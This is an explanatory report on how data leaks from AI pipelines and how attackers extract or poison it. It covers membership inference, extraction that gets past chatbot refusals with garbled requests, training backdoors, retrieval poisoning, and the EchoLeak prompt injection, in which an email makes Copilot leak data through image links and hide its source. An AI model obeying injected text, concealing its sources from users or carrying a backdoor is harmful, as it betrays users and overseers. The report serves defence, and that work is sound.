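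Microsoft's data exposure began in July 2020, when its AI researchers posted a link on the code-sharing site GitHub for downloading image-recognition models from the company's cloud storage. According to Wiz's *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers*, the link opened the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private files. The files contained backups of two employees' workstations, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal messages from 359 people. The link expired in October 2021, and the next day somebody extended it to 2051. Wiz discovered it in June 2023, during a scan for misconfigured storage, and Microsoft disabled it two days later.

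The files had been open for almost three years, but an administrator who inspected the account would have seen it marked private, because links of this type gave access without changing the account's settings. Microsoft's cloud also kept no central list of such links. This link let anyone overwrite files as well. The models were in a format based on pickle, so an attacker could have replaced them with versions that ran hostile code on the computer of every researcher who loaded them. According to The Record, Microsoft said the link had exposed no customer data.

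The Chinese AI company DeepSeek overlooked the data in its logs. In January 2025, researchers at Wiz listed about 30 of the company's internet addresses, checked them for unusual open connections and within minutes found a database that required no password. It held over a million log entries, which included users' chats in plain text and secret keys for DeepSeek's services. The entries went back to 6 January, and Fortune (2025) covered the discovery on 31 January, so the log covered at most a few weeks. It is less clear how long the database had been open. DeepSeek closed it promptly after Wiz contacted the company. The researchers only listed the database's contents, for ethical reasons, and did not count the users affected.

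Retrieval stores turn up in the same way. UpGuard, another security company, surveyed 406 open databases running Chroma, a program for storing documents with their embeddings, and found that most were used only in rudimentary ways. UpGuard's *The Force that Surrounds Us* describes a more serious one, which held personal details of designers around the world. A large Australian technology company had collected the details, but a tiny Russian firm ran the database on an Estonian internet address. A designer who asked the Australian company to delete those details would have had no reason to know about the database.

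Training data can also contain credentials. Common Crawl is a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train language models. *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data* (Leon, 2025) describes a scan of its December 2024 edition, which holds about 400 terabytes from 2.67 billion pages. The scanning tool tested each suspected key or password on the service it belonged to and found 11,908 that worked. Web developers had written them into the public code of their pages, and 63% appeared on more than one page. Despite the title, the researchers had no access to DeepSeek's own dataset.

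Leon's team had too many website owners to contact, so it worked with the services whose customers had leaked the most keys to cancel or replace several thousand keys. Once a key is cancelled, any copies left in training sets are harmless. Copies of a medical letter matter more because the letter cannot be cancelled.

Labelling contractors hold project documents as well as the examples that clients send them. In June 2025, Business Insider found that Scale AI, which supplies training data to large AI companies, had been running client projects from public Google Docs. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes 85 documents open to anyone with the link, including at least seven confidential instruction manuals for Google's projects. Strangers could also edit some of the files.

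Mercor, a startup that recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, confirmed a breach in spring 2026. Nolan (2026) reports that hackers had planted code that stole credentials in LiteLLM, a free library for connecting software to AI services. Developers removed the code within hours of its discovery, but Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. An extortion gang then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, a figure Mercor did not confirm. The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have revealed how AI companies choose and label their training data.

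Workers' data was at risk too. In the Wall Street Journal, Bindley (2026) counted at least seven class-action lawsuits over the breach, with allegations that it exposed recorded job interviews, facial scans and screenshots of contractors' computers. If the insurer's labelling contractor takes such screenshots, some may show the surgeon's letter, and nobody at the insurer would think to ask the contractor to delete them.

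A company can also lose track of data by buying AI through a middleman. 302.ai sells access to ChatGPT, Claude and many other models through a single service. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes an open storage folder with 22.72 terabytes of customers' data, most of it images, video and audio. The folder also held more than 144,000 chat logs. Some included home addresses and dates of birth, and some came from a manufacturer's customer support chatbot. The manufacturer's customers had little way of knowing that their questions were going to 302.ai. Cybernews found the folder on 2 August 2026, told the company on 11 August and saw that it had closed on 8 September. The files were open for at least five weeks, though Cybernews had no evidence that criminals had taken them.

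All of these exposures were discovered by chance. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes a more systematic approach. From July to November 2026, HD Moore's team at the security company Dragos sent AI providers about two million prompts containing canaries, which are fake passwords, keys and web addresses that no legitimate system would use. Any attempt to use one would show that someone had seen the prompt.

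Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* summarises a test with fake keys that found signs of a breach at three or more providers. In the worst case, attackers stole a couple of hundred fake keys for Amazon's cloud, tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. Real customers' prompts had passed through the same systems, so the attackers almost certainly copied those too. On one marketplace, resellers could read and keep customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools, without breaking into anything.

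Some providers also seemed to ignore customers' privacy settings, including one that promises to retain no data. Prompts sent to US companies went on to Chinese AI organisations, and something opened a few of the planted web addresses months after the only prompt that contained them. An opened address is weaker evidence of theft than a used key because an automatic scanner could have opened it, but even a scanner could have found the address only if somebody had kept the text. As Moore put it, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". The insurer's contract with the company that computes its embeddings may likewise include little about where that company sends the text next.

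Employees can create new places for data without buying anything. Lovable turns a plain description into a working web application, so a handler untrained in programming could build a tracker for claimants' physiotherapy appointments in an afternoon. In November 2026, the German security firm Crissy Field examined 159,041 Lovable projects found through Common Crawl. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, 34,545 stored their data with a service called Supabase, and 24,664 of those returned records to anyone who requested them. Some of those records were probably meant to be public, such as a restaurant's menu, but 7,403 sites exposed email addresses.

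One property management company's database contained AI-written summaries of its internal emails about tenants and owners. The summaries were a derived copy of the emails, stored in an application whose makers had never set rules for who could read its data. Nobody had broken into the company's mail system, and a search of the mailboxes for leaked messages would have found nothing missing.

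## What can an attacker read out of a model?

An attacker who never reaches the insurer's storage may still learn about the surgeon's letter from the systems that processed it. Training on the letter changed the assistant's weights slightly, the retrieval store holds an embedding of it, and handlers' questions about it crossed a network. None of these is a readable copy, but an attacker can sometimes work backwards from them. Six attacks do this, and they need different kinds of access:

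| Attack | Access it needs | What it yields | Main defence | Cost of the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | The record itself, and usually the model's word probabilities | Whether the record was in the training data | Differential privacy, which adds noise during training | A less accurate model |
| Training-data extraction | Queries, and often the words just before the target | Passages of training text | Removing private details and repeated text; differential privacy | Preparation time; a less accurate model |
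| Embedding inversion | Stolen embeddings, and usually queries to the program that made them | Some or all of the original text | Guarding embeddings as strictly as text; adding noise | More access checks; worse search results |
| Cache timing | An account on the same service | Whether someone recently sent a particular prompt | A separate cache for each customer | Slower and dearer answers |
| Traffic analysis | A view of the encrypted connection | The topic of a conversation | Padding messages and sending words in batches | More data to send; less fluid answers |
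| Model copying | Many queries | A model that behaves similarly | Query limits and less detailed answers | Inconvenience for honest users |

### Was a record in the training data?

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker must already have the record or a good guess at it, so the attack doesn't reveal what the surgeon wrote. But because the assistant's fine-tuning set consists of closed claims, an employer with a copy of the surgeon's letter could learn that an employee had made a claim.

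Attackers usually look at the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. Training lowers the loss on the training examples, so a low loss suggests that a text was among them. But a letter full of stock phrases can have a low loss even if the model never trained on it. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) solves this by estimating what loss would be normal for that text.

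The attacker trains a set of reference models on similar data, half of them with the letter and half without, and measures the loss of each one on the letter. The attacker fits a bell curve to the losses in each half, then measures the loss ℓ of the insurer's model and calculates:

Λ = p_in(ℓ) / p_out(ℓ)

Here p_in(ℓ) is the height at ℓ of the curve for models trained with the letter, and p_out(ℓ) is the height for models trained without it. Suppose, for illustration, that the average loss is 2.0 with the letter and 2.6 without it, and that both curves have a standard deviation of 0.2. If the insurer's model has a loss of 2.1, the ratio is about 20, so that loss is about 20 times as likely if the letter was in the training data. The attacker concludes that the letter was in the training data if the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

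A higher threshold misses more members but produces fewer false alarms. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attack identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of non-members that it mistakes for members. Researchers report the true positive rate at a low false positive rate, often 0.1%, because most records were never in the training set. For example, an attacker might have 100,000 medical letters, of which 100 were in the insurer's training data. The attack would wrongly pick out about 10,000 letters at a false positive rate of 10%, but about 100 at 0.1%.

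Average accuracy can hide this problem. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about everyone else, and the other has a 50.05% chance of being right about anybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy, and the breach is serious for the few people it identifies. They also tested a simple attack that uses only the loss. It was right 60% of the time on an image classifier, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where it should have been most reliable.

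At low false positive rates, the ratio test succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) reports a further improvement of over 25% in the true positive rate, so a model that resists today's attacks may not resist later ones.

### Why language models are harder targets

Faulty tests made membership inference on language models look easier than it is. One popular test used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from 2023 onwards as non-members. Because writing changes over the years, a program that only counted words, with no access to any model, could identify 94.7% of the members at a false positive rate of 5%.

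*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a fairer test. It takes a copy of a model saved partway through training and compares text the model had already trained on with text that came later in the training order. That order was random, so the two sets differed systematically only in whether the model had trained on them. None of the six published attacks tested did significantly better than chance on models with up to 2.8 billion weights.

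Those attacks don't use reference models, which take a lot of compute to train. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 of them, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They measured success by AUC, the chance that an attack gives a random member a higher score than a random non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

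When training went through the data once, as is typical, the AUC never reached 0.7, and it was only 0.55 for the largest model. Ten passes over the same data raised the AUC from 0.57 to 0.80 for one model. Longer documents and those from late in the training run were easier to identify. Even the most confident results were often wrong. In one test, 287 of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores had not been in the training data.

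Membership is also hard to define for web text. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a document outside the training set may overlap heavily with one inside it. A paraphrase can preserve private information without matching the original text.

Fine-tuned models are probably more exposed. Their training sets are smaller, engineers often train on the data several times, and an attacker may be able to download the base model (the version before fine-tuning) to use as a reference. *JUMP* (Jun and No, 2026) attacked two fine-tuned diffusion language models, which fill in gaps throughout a text instead of writing from left to right. The average AUC was 0.90 on one model and 0.94 on the other with the base model as a reference, and 0.61 and 0.64 without it. If the insurer's vendor publishes its base model, an attacker can use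 it in the same way, but would still need the assistant's word probabilities, which the insurer has no reason to show to users.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is the standard defence, and it comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires a training procedure to behave almost the same way whether or not any one record is in the data. Formally, take two datasets D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set A of possible results. A training procedure M satisfies differential privacy if:

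P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A) + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how far the two probabilities can differ, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Smaller values mean more privacy.

A limit on membership inference follows directly. Let A be the set of all models that would lead the attacker to conclude that the letter was in the training data. If it was, the probability that training produces a model in A is the true positive rate. If it wasn't, that probability is the false positive rate. This gives the bound that Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) state in *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*:

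true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

According to *That which we call private* (2019), the bound holds for any test an attacker could devise. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, and ignoring δ, an attacker can identify at most 0.27% of members when ε = 1, which is hardly better than guessing, and about 15% when ε = 5. The bound reaches 100% when ε is about 6.9, so above that it no longer limits the attacker. When ε = 8, for example, the formula gives 298%.

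A model with a weak guarantee may still be well protected in practice, because the proof covers even an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset, and real attackers know far less. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (2024) considers an attacker who knows only that the training set is a random half of some larger pool. It proves that this attacker can guess membership correctly at most two thirds of the time against some procedures that don't satisfy differential privacy for any value of ε.

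To train a model this way, engineers limit how far each example can move the weights (clipping), then add random noise. The guarantee applies to whatever they count as one record. If a claimant's phone number appears in ten letters and each letter counts as one record, a guarantee of ε = 1 per letter weakens to ε = 10 for the phone number, which is no use at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

Software errors can also undermine the guarantee. Cebere and colleagues audited 12 open-source differential privacy libraries and found 13 violations. Some came from miscalculating how much one record could change a result, so the software added too little noise.

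### Getting training text back out

Training-data extraction recovers the text itself, because models can reproduce some of their training data word for word. Researchers call this memorisation. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), another team led by Nicholas Carlini generated a large amount of text with GPT-2, an early language model, and used membership inference to pick out 1,800 passages that might have been memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, including some with people's names and contact details.

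Chatbots are harder to attack because their makers train them to answer users rather than continue a text. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues got around this by asking ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, which eventually made it produce training data. About $200 of queries yielded more than 10,000 memorised passages. They counted a passage only if at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words) exactly matched a collection of likely training data. The longest was slightly over 4,000 characters, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026).

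An attacker who has a model's weights can see the probability of every possible next word and control how the model chooses among them. In 2025, A. Feder Cooper and colleagues used that control on Llama 3.1 70B, a model with public weights. Starting from a short opening passage, they reproduced all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* almost word for word.

Exact matching underestimates the risk of extraction. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly but an 86% chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A filter that blocks only exact copies would miss these near-exact ones. Larger models were generally at higher risk. The rate of exact extraction for *The Great Gatsby* rose from 1.2% in the smallest of three models to 20.9% in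 the largest.

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether the safeguards on commercial models prevent this. In August and September 2025, they gave four models the opening of a book, asked for the continuation, and kept asking for more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly garbled versions of the request until one worked. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. These are their best results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

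| Model | Garbled requests before one worked | Share of the book extracted | Cost of extracting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None needed | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None needed | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

The researchers used different settings for each model, so these figures don't rank the models by risk. Most of their other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. As a check, they tried a novel published after the models' training data ended, and the attack failed on all four. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the rest of the book may still be in its weights. All four models are now old, but the attack still worked on some of them in December 2025, three months after the researchers warned the companies.

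Fine-tuning can also bring out memorised text. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on some of an author's books, then prompted them with plot summaries of other books by the same author. The models recalled text word for word. A vendor that trains its model to refuse requests for memorised text can't assume that the refusals will survive a customer's fine-tuning.

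### How often must a secret appear?

Copies of a famous novel are all over the web, but the surgeon's letter may appear in the fine-tuning data only once. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) measured how much repetition affects what an attacker can extract. They fine-tuned four small models on data that included 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each appearing between 1 and 50 times. Their attacker could only query the model and knew the words just before each address or number.

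A separate test on one of the models, Gemma 2, varied how many times the same 50 items were repeated. The model output none of them after a single appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Another model, Gemma 3, output almost none at ten repetitions and 62% at fifty. All four models had only one or two billion weights, and larger ones may behave differently.

A claimant's phone number could easily appear ten times in the insurer's data, because it may be on every letter in the file. The cheapest defence is to replace such details with placeholders before fine-tuning. This takes some engineering time, and the software that finds the details will miss a few.

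Noor and colleagues also tested the two parts of differential privacy separately. Clipping alone delayed extraction in two models, but in Gemma 3 it raised the extraction rate at 50 repetitions from 62% to 83%. When they added noise to reach ε = 5, none of 9,600 extraction attempts succeeded. The formal guarantee applies to a single example and gives little assurance for an address repeated 50 times, so this protection is only an experimental result, and a stronger attack might defeat it.

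Accuracy fell sharply. In one test, the models had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 78.8% to 47.4% in a small Llama model and from 86.5% to 73.8% in Gemma 2. An insurer would struggle to justify a drop as large as Llama's in an assistant that handlers rely on to read claims.

A vendor can also apply differential privacy from the start of training. Google did this for *VaultGemma* (2025), a model with one billion weights, which guarantees ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google's researchers tested the model on about a million samples of its training data and detected no memorisation, though they found some in all the other Gemma models. However, it performs about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. It scored 11 on a trivia benchmark, compared with 40 for an ordinary Gemma model of the same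 size.

A vendor's use of differential privacy in training doesn't protect the data a customer later uses for fine-tuning. When Noor and colleagues fine-tuned VaultGemma without differential privacy, they recovered 46% of the items that appeared 50 times.

Membership tests are a poor way to predict extraction. Of the training documents that Hayes and colleagues' attack identified most confidently and correctly, even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts to extract with 90% confidence. In Noor and colleagues' experiments, one membership score separated training data from other data with an AUC above 0.96 in several models, but was little better than chance, at 0.54, at predicting which items would be extracted. The insurer would learn more by planting fake phone numbers in its fine-tuning data and trying to extract them.

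### Recovering text from embeddings

An attacker can recover text from stolen embeddings, which a company may treat as anonymous because they look meaningless. Similar texts have similar embeddings, so a program can guess a text, compute the guess's embedding, compare it with the stolen one, and revise the guess to bring the two closer. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), John Morris and colleagues used this method to recover 92% of 32-token passages exactly. Longer passages were harder to recover exactly.

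This method requires the attacker to query the embedding program that the victim used. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (2025) weakens that requirement by translating embeddings from an unknown program into those of a familiar one. An attacker can infer sensitive facts about the original documents from the translated embeddings, but can't necessarily recover the exact wording.

Adding a little noise to the embeddings makes the text harder to recover, and Morris and colleagues found that search could still work well with it. But an attacker who expects the noise may be able to adapt, and more noise makes the search worse. It is safer to give embeddings the same access rules and deletion dates as the documents they came from.

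Many retrieval stores keep the original text beside the embeddings, so a thief can read the text and doesn't need the attack. The attack matters more if the insurer deletes the surgeon's letter but keeps the embedding, or gives embeddings to a contractor because it assumes nobody can read them.

### Leaks through caches and encrypted traffic

Some attacks use a side channel, which is a by-product of the system's work, such as the time it takes. Many AI providers cache the calculations for the beginning of a prompt so that they can respond sooner when another prompt starts the same way. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess and time the response. A fast response suggests that somebody else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning.

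This can confirm a guess but can't reveal an unknown prompt directly, and network delays make the timing noisy. It works best on predictable text, such as a standard form with one unknown detail. In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues found evidence that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. Several changed their systems after the researchers contacted them. A separate cache for each customer closes this leak, but the provider then has to repeat calculations it could have reused.

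Chatbots usually send an answer a few words at a time, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of each piece, which creates another side channel. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi network, can compare these sizes and timings with those of known conversations.

Microsoft researchers demonstrated this in November 2025 with an attack called Whisper Leak. They trained a program to recognise questions about the legality of money laundering among thousands of unrelated questions, and tested it on 28 language models. They estimated that if only one conversation in 10,000 were about that topic, the program would catch between 5% and 20% of those conversations on 17 of the models, without flagging any others. A government looking for people who ask about a banned subject might accept missing the rest.

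Whisper Leak identifies a conversation's topic but not its words. An earlier attack, from Roy Weiss and colleagues' *What Was Your Prompt?* (2024), used the length of each encrypted token to reconstruct 29% of AI assistants' responses, although not always word for word.

Providers can add random padding to each message, send several words at once, or insert dummy data. Padding uses more bandwidth, and sending words in batches makes the answer appear in bursts. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI adopted defences after the Whisper Leak researchers contacted them, but none of the methods Whisper Leak tested removed the leak completely. The insurer can make the attack harder by sending handlers' traffic through its own encrypted network, though this wouldn't help the handler who uses a free chatbot from a personal phone.

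### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker can copy a model without access to its weights by sending it many inputs, recording the outputs, and training their own model on the pairs. *SoK* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) calls the result a surrogate model. It needs to behave like the original but can have a different design.

The insurer's fraud model is an obvious target, since a fraudster could test false claims on a copy. Duddu and colleagues point out that criminals could work together. Someone searching for inputs that fool a model usually throws away the failed attempts, but another attacker could use those attempts and the model's answers to train a copy. Queries can also reveal facts about the training data as a whole, such as the ratio of women to men.

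Detailed answers make a model easier to copy. An attacker learns more about the fraud model from a score of 0.73 than from "approved", so the insurer should show claimants only the decision. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) used the probabilities that OpenAI's service returned to calculate the final layer of two of OpenAI's smaller models, for less than $20. OpenAI and Google restricted their services in response.

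Companies can also limit how many queries each customer sends and look for suspicious patterns. Limits annoy heavy users, and an attacker can get around them by opening many accounts. Differential privacy doesn't prevent copying, because it hides the influence of single records but preserves the model's general behaviour, which the copier wants.

### Which of these attacks happen outside the laboratory?

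The NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues lists model copying only under predictive systems, but the largest known cases involve language models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude for training their own models.

Copyright owners have a strong reason to attempt extraction, because the results can serve as evidence in court. According to Ahmed and colleagues, the judges in two US copyright cases noted that the plaintiffs had not shown compelling evidence that a model could reproduce their works. In a case against OpenAI, a German court found that memorised text in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy. That ruling was under appeal in January 2026. There is no comparable public evidence of criminals using extraction to steal personal records from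 a model's weights.

The public evidence on membership inference, embedding inversion, cache timing and traffic analysis consists of demonstrations by researchers. This is only weak evidence that real attacks are rare, because most of the queries involved look like normal use and recording encrypted traffic leaves nothing in the victim's logs.

A better reason to expect few such attacks is that thieves have easier options. Anyone who found DeepSeek's open database could read users' chats without attacking a model. A thief with a handler's password can ask the insurer's assistant for the surgeon's letter, and the assistant will quote it from the retrieval store. The insurer will prevent more theft by strictly limiting which cases each login can open than by training with differential privacy.

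Those limits apply to an attacker who only reads. Duddu and colleagues describe how an attacker who can also add training data may make other people's records easier to identify. A stranger's email may also cause the assistant to send documents out using its own tools.

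## What can an attacker do by writing into the data?

An insurer has to accept documents from strangers, so an attacker who wants to change its data can file a claim. The effect depends on how a machine learning system uses the document. If engineers train a model on it, it can alter the weights and therefore the answers every claims handler gets. If it goes into the retrieval store, it can alter the answers to particular questions. If an assistant follows the document's text as an instruction, the assistant may act within seconds, using the insurer's tools.

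### Poisoning the training data

Data poisoning means adding or altering data to make a system that learns from it or retrieves it behave as the attacker wants. Crude poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which its owners will probably notice. A backdoor is harder to spot because the model misbehaves only when a chosen trigger, such as an unusual phrase, appears in its input, and the owners' tests are unlikely to include that trigger. To create a backdoor, the attacker plants training examples that pair the trigger with the unwanted behaviour, and the model learns the pairing as it would any other pattern.

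Someone at the insurer's labelling contractor could mark every claim from one garage as fully documented, whatever the file contains. Once fine-tuned on those labels, the assistant might tell handlers that any claim naming that garage is fully documented.

Earlier studies usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would be 260 million tokens for a model trained on 260 billion. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested whether attackers need that much. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Bigger models normally train on more text, and the biggest here saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers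 scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. A rise of 50 after the trigger counted as a working backdoor. The attack failed with 100 documents, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. Those 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens, so a bigger dataset gave no protection. It may even help the attacker, who needs the same number of documents and has more places to plant them.

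Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the backdoor. An insurer that capped any single source at 1% of its 200,000 closed claims could still let in 2,000 claims from one attacker.

The experiment used gibberish output, which is easy to measure but of little use to most attackers, and a subtler behaviour may take more examples. The team did not test whether backdoors planted at the start survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. When they kept training one poisoned model on clean text, its backdoor slowly weakened. The attacker also has to get the documents into the dataset, though the paper cites an earlier estimate that up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text was open to malicious edits.

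### When clean data makes the poison stronger

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that clean data can be what makes a poisoning attack work.

Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. Training a fresh copy of the same model on such output can pass on the first copy's habits, an effect known as subliminal learning. The 5,000 lists contained no German, and a fresh copy trained on them alone never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on both sets answered 72% of Michael's everyday questions in German, but never answered other users in German. Training for longer on the poisoned lists didn't have this effect, and using 20 times as many of them produced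 German at most 4% of the time.

The proposed explanation is a simple regression. Every poisoned example contains both the number task and the name Michael, so these examples alone don't show which of the two goes with German. In a simplified version, training gives the task a weight *a* and the name a weight *b*. The poisoned examples require only that *a* + *b* = 1, and training on them alone tends to put most of the weight on the task. The model then answers in English when Michael asks for a short story, because the task is absent. Adding clean examples, which contain the task without any German, forces *a* towards 0 and leaves *b* close to 1, so the name becomes a trigger for German.

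The effect doesn't depend on subliminal learning. Another test used 600 poisoned examples, in which Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete American name, and 20,000 clean examples, in which other users got names still in use. The share of answers to Michael in a nineteenth-century style rose from 8.1% to 71.9%. When the poisoned examples showed cheating on graded tasks instead, harmful answers rose less, from 6.7% to 15.7%, and only under the system prompt that accompanied the cheating.

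An engineer at the insurer who distrusts a batch of labelled claims might fine-tune a small test model on that batch alone and see whether it misbehaves. Clarke and colleagues' result means that passing this test is weak evidence that the batch is safe, because the insurer's genuine claims could later supply the contrast the batch lacks. It's better to train one model on all the data and another on everything except the batch, then compare them. The engineer still has to guess the trigger. The experiments used small models, and the clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poison, but claims from one insurer do closely resemble each other.

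Defences at this stage are limited. Filtering can remove gibberish, but it won't remove a plausible claim with a wrong label. Provenance checks record who supplied and who labelled each example, so engineers can exclude everything from a source they suspect. The insurer could also have a second contractor label the same sample of claims and compare the results. This would expose the favoured garage, but not a ring of claimants whose documents are false and whose labels are right.

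### Planting a passage in the retrieval store

Poisoning a retrieval store is quicker than poisoning a model, because a document can influence answers as soon as the software has indexed it. The attack works only if the system retrieves the planted passage and the model then bases its answer on it.

The retrieval system computes an embedding of the handler's question, compares it with the embedding of every stored passage, and gives the model the closest few, often five. Other passages have no influence on the answer. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) splits the planted passage into two parts, one for each condition. The first part makes the passage resemble the question. An attacker who knows nothing about the retrieval software can use the question itself, which works well because no other text is closer to it. The second part is a short paragraph that states the false answer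 as fact. The attacker has a language model write it, then checks that a model shown only this paragraph gives that answer.

The researchers chose 100 factual questions and a wrong answer to each, then added five passages per question to a store of 2,681,468 texts from Wikipedia. The attacker could neither read the store nor query the models behind it. With the model PaLM 2, the system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Leaving out one ingredient shows what each contributes:

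| What the attacker planted | Share of retrieved passages that came from the attacker | Questions that got the attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| An order to give the false answer | 73% | 62% |
| The question and the false statement | 96% | 97% |

The setup favoured the attacker because the system retrieved five passages and the attacker had planted five, so the model hardly ever received a genuine passage that contradicted them. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a newer attack, CorruptRAG, which is limited to one planted text per question and still did better than earlier attacks on several datasets. Both attacks require the attacker to predict what somebody will ask. The models Zou and colleagues tested are also old now, and a current one might detect conflicts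 between its sources more often.

Zou and colleagues tried rewording text before retrieval and screening out passages with unusual perplexity, but neither was enough. A planted passage is fluent, so it doesn't stand out as gibberish would, and it doesn't have to contain any instruction that a filter could catch.

At the insurer, a claimant could include a paragraph in a repair estimate that reads like the company's own guidance on windscreen claims. If the assistant searches all documents together, it might quote that paragraph to a handler working on someone else's case. The insurer can prevent this by keeping its guidance in a separate collection that only staff can edit, and having the assistant search only that collection for questions about policy. This depends on where a passage came from, so nobody has to judge whether it is true. The separation doesn't help within the claimant's own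 case, where the claimant is the proper source of the estimate and a false figure is ordinary insurance fraud.

An agent's memory can make a planted statement last longer. Suppose the assistant reads in a claimant's email that a supervisor has already approved the estimate, and saves that as a note. In the next session, it finds the statement in its own records with no sign that an outsider wrote it. Deleting the email doesn't remove the note. Each note should therefore record its source, and the assistant should trust a note taken from a claimant's email no more than the email itself.

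### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions for the model rather than just a false statement. Instructions and data reach the model through the same channel. Developers can insert markers to show where the claimant's email begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. The model has learned in training to give text inside them less authority, but nothing in its computation enforces this, so other text can outweigh that tendency.

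The wording of a request doesn't show whether it is an attack. "Please use my new bank details" is a request that a handler needs to hear about, and a good summary would include it. It becomes an attack only if the assistant changes the bank details on its own. The difference depends on who has the authority to ask, and the text doesn't provide reliable evidence of that. A program can check that a date field contains a date, but Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak* that free-form language has no fixed format to check against.

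### EchoLeak

Reddy and Gujral describe a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their emails and files. Researchers at the company Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and named it EchoLeak. In their demonstration, an outsider sends an employee an email that looks like normal business correspondence. Later, when the employee asks Copilot about an internal matter, Copilot retrieves the email along with confidential documents. The email's text leads Copilot to put private details into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's software requests the image to display it, which sends the details to the outsider's server without the employee having to click on anything.

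The attack got past three Microsoft safeguards. The email was worded as if for a human reader, so the classifier for injected instructions didn't catch it. A filter removed links to outside sites but missed one way of writing them. Images could load only from a list of approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft service that would fetch outside addresses on request. The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the answer didn't show the employee that the email was the source of the problem.

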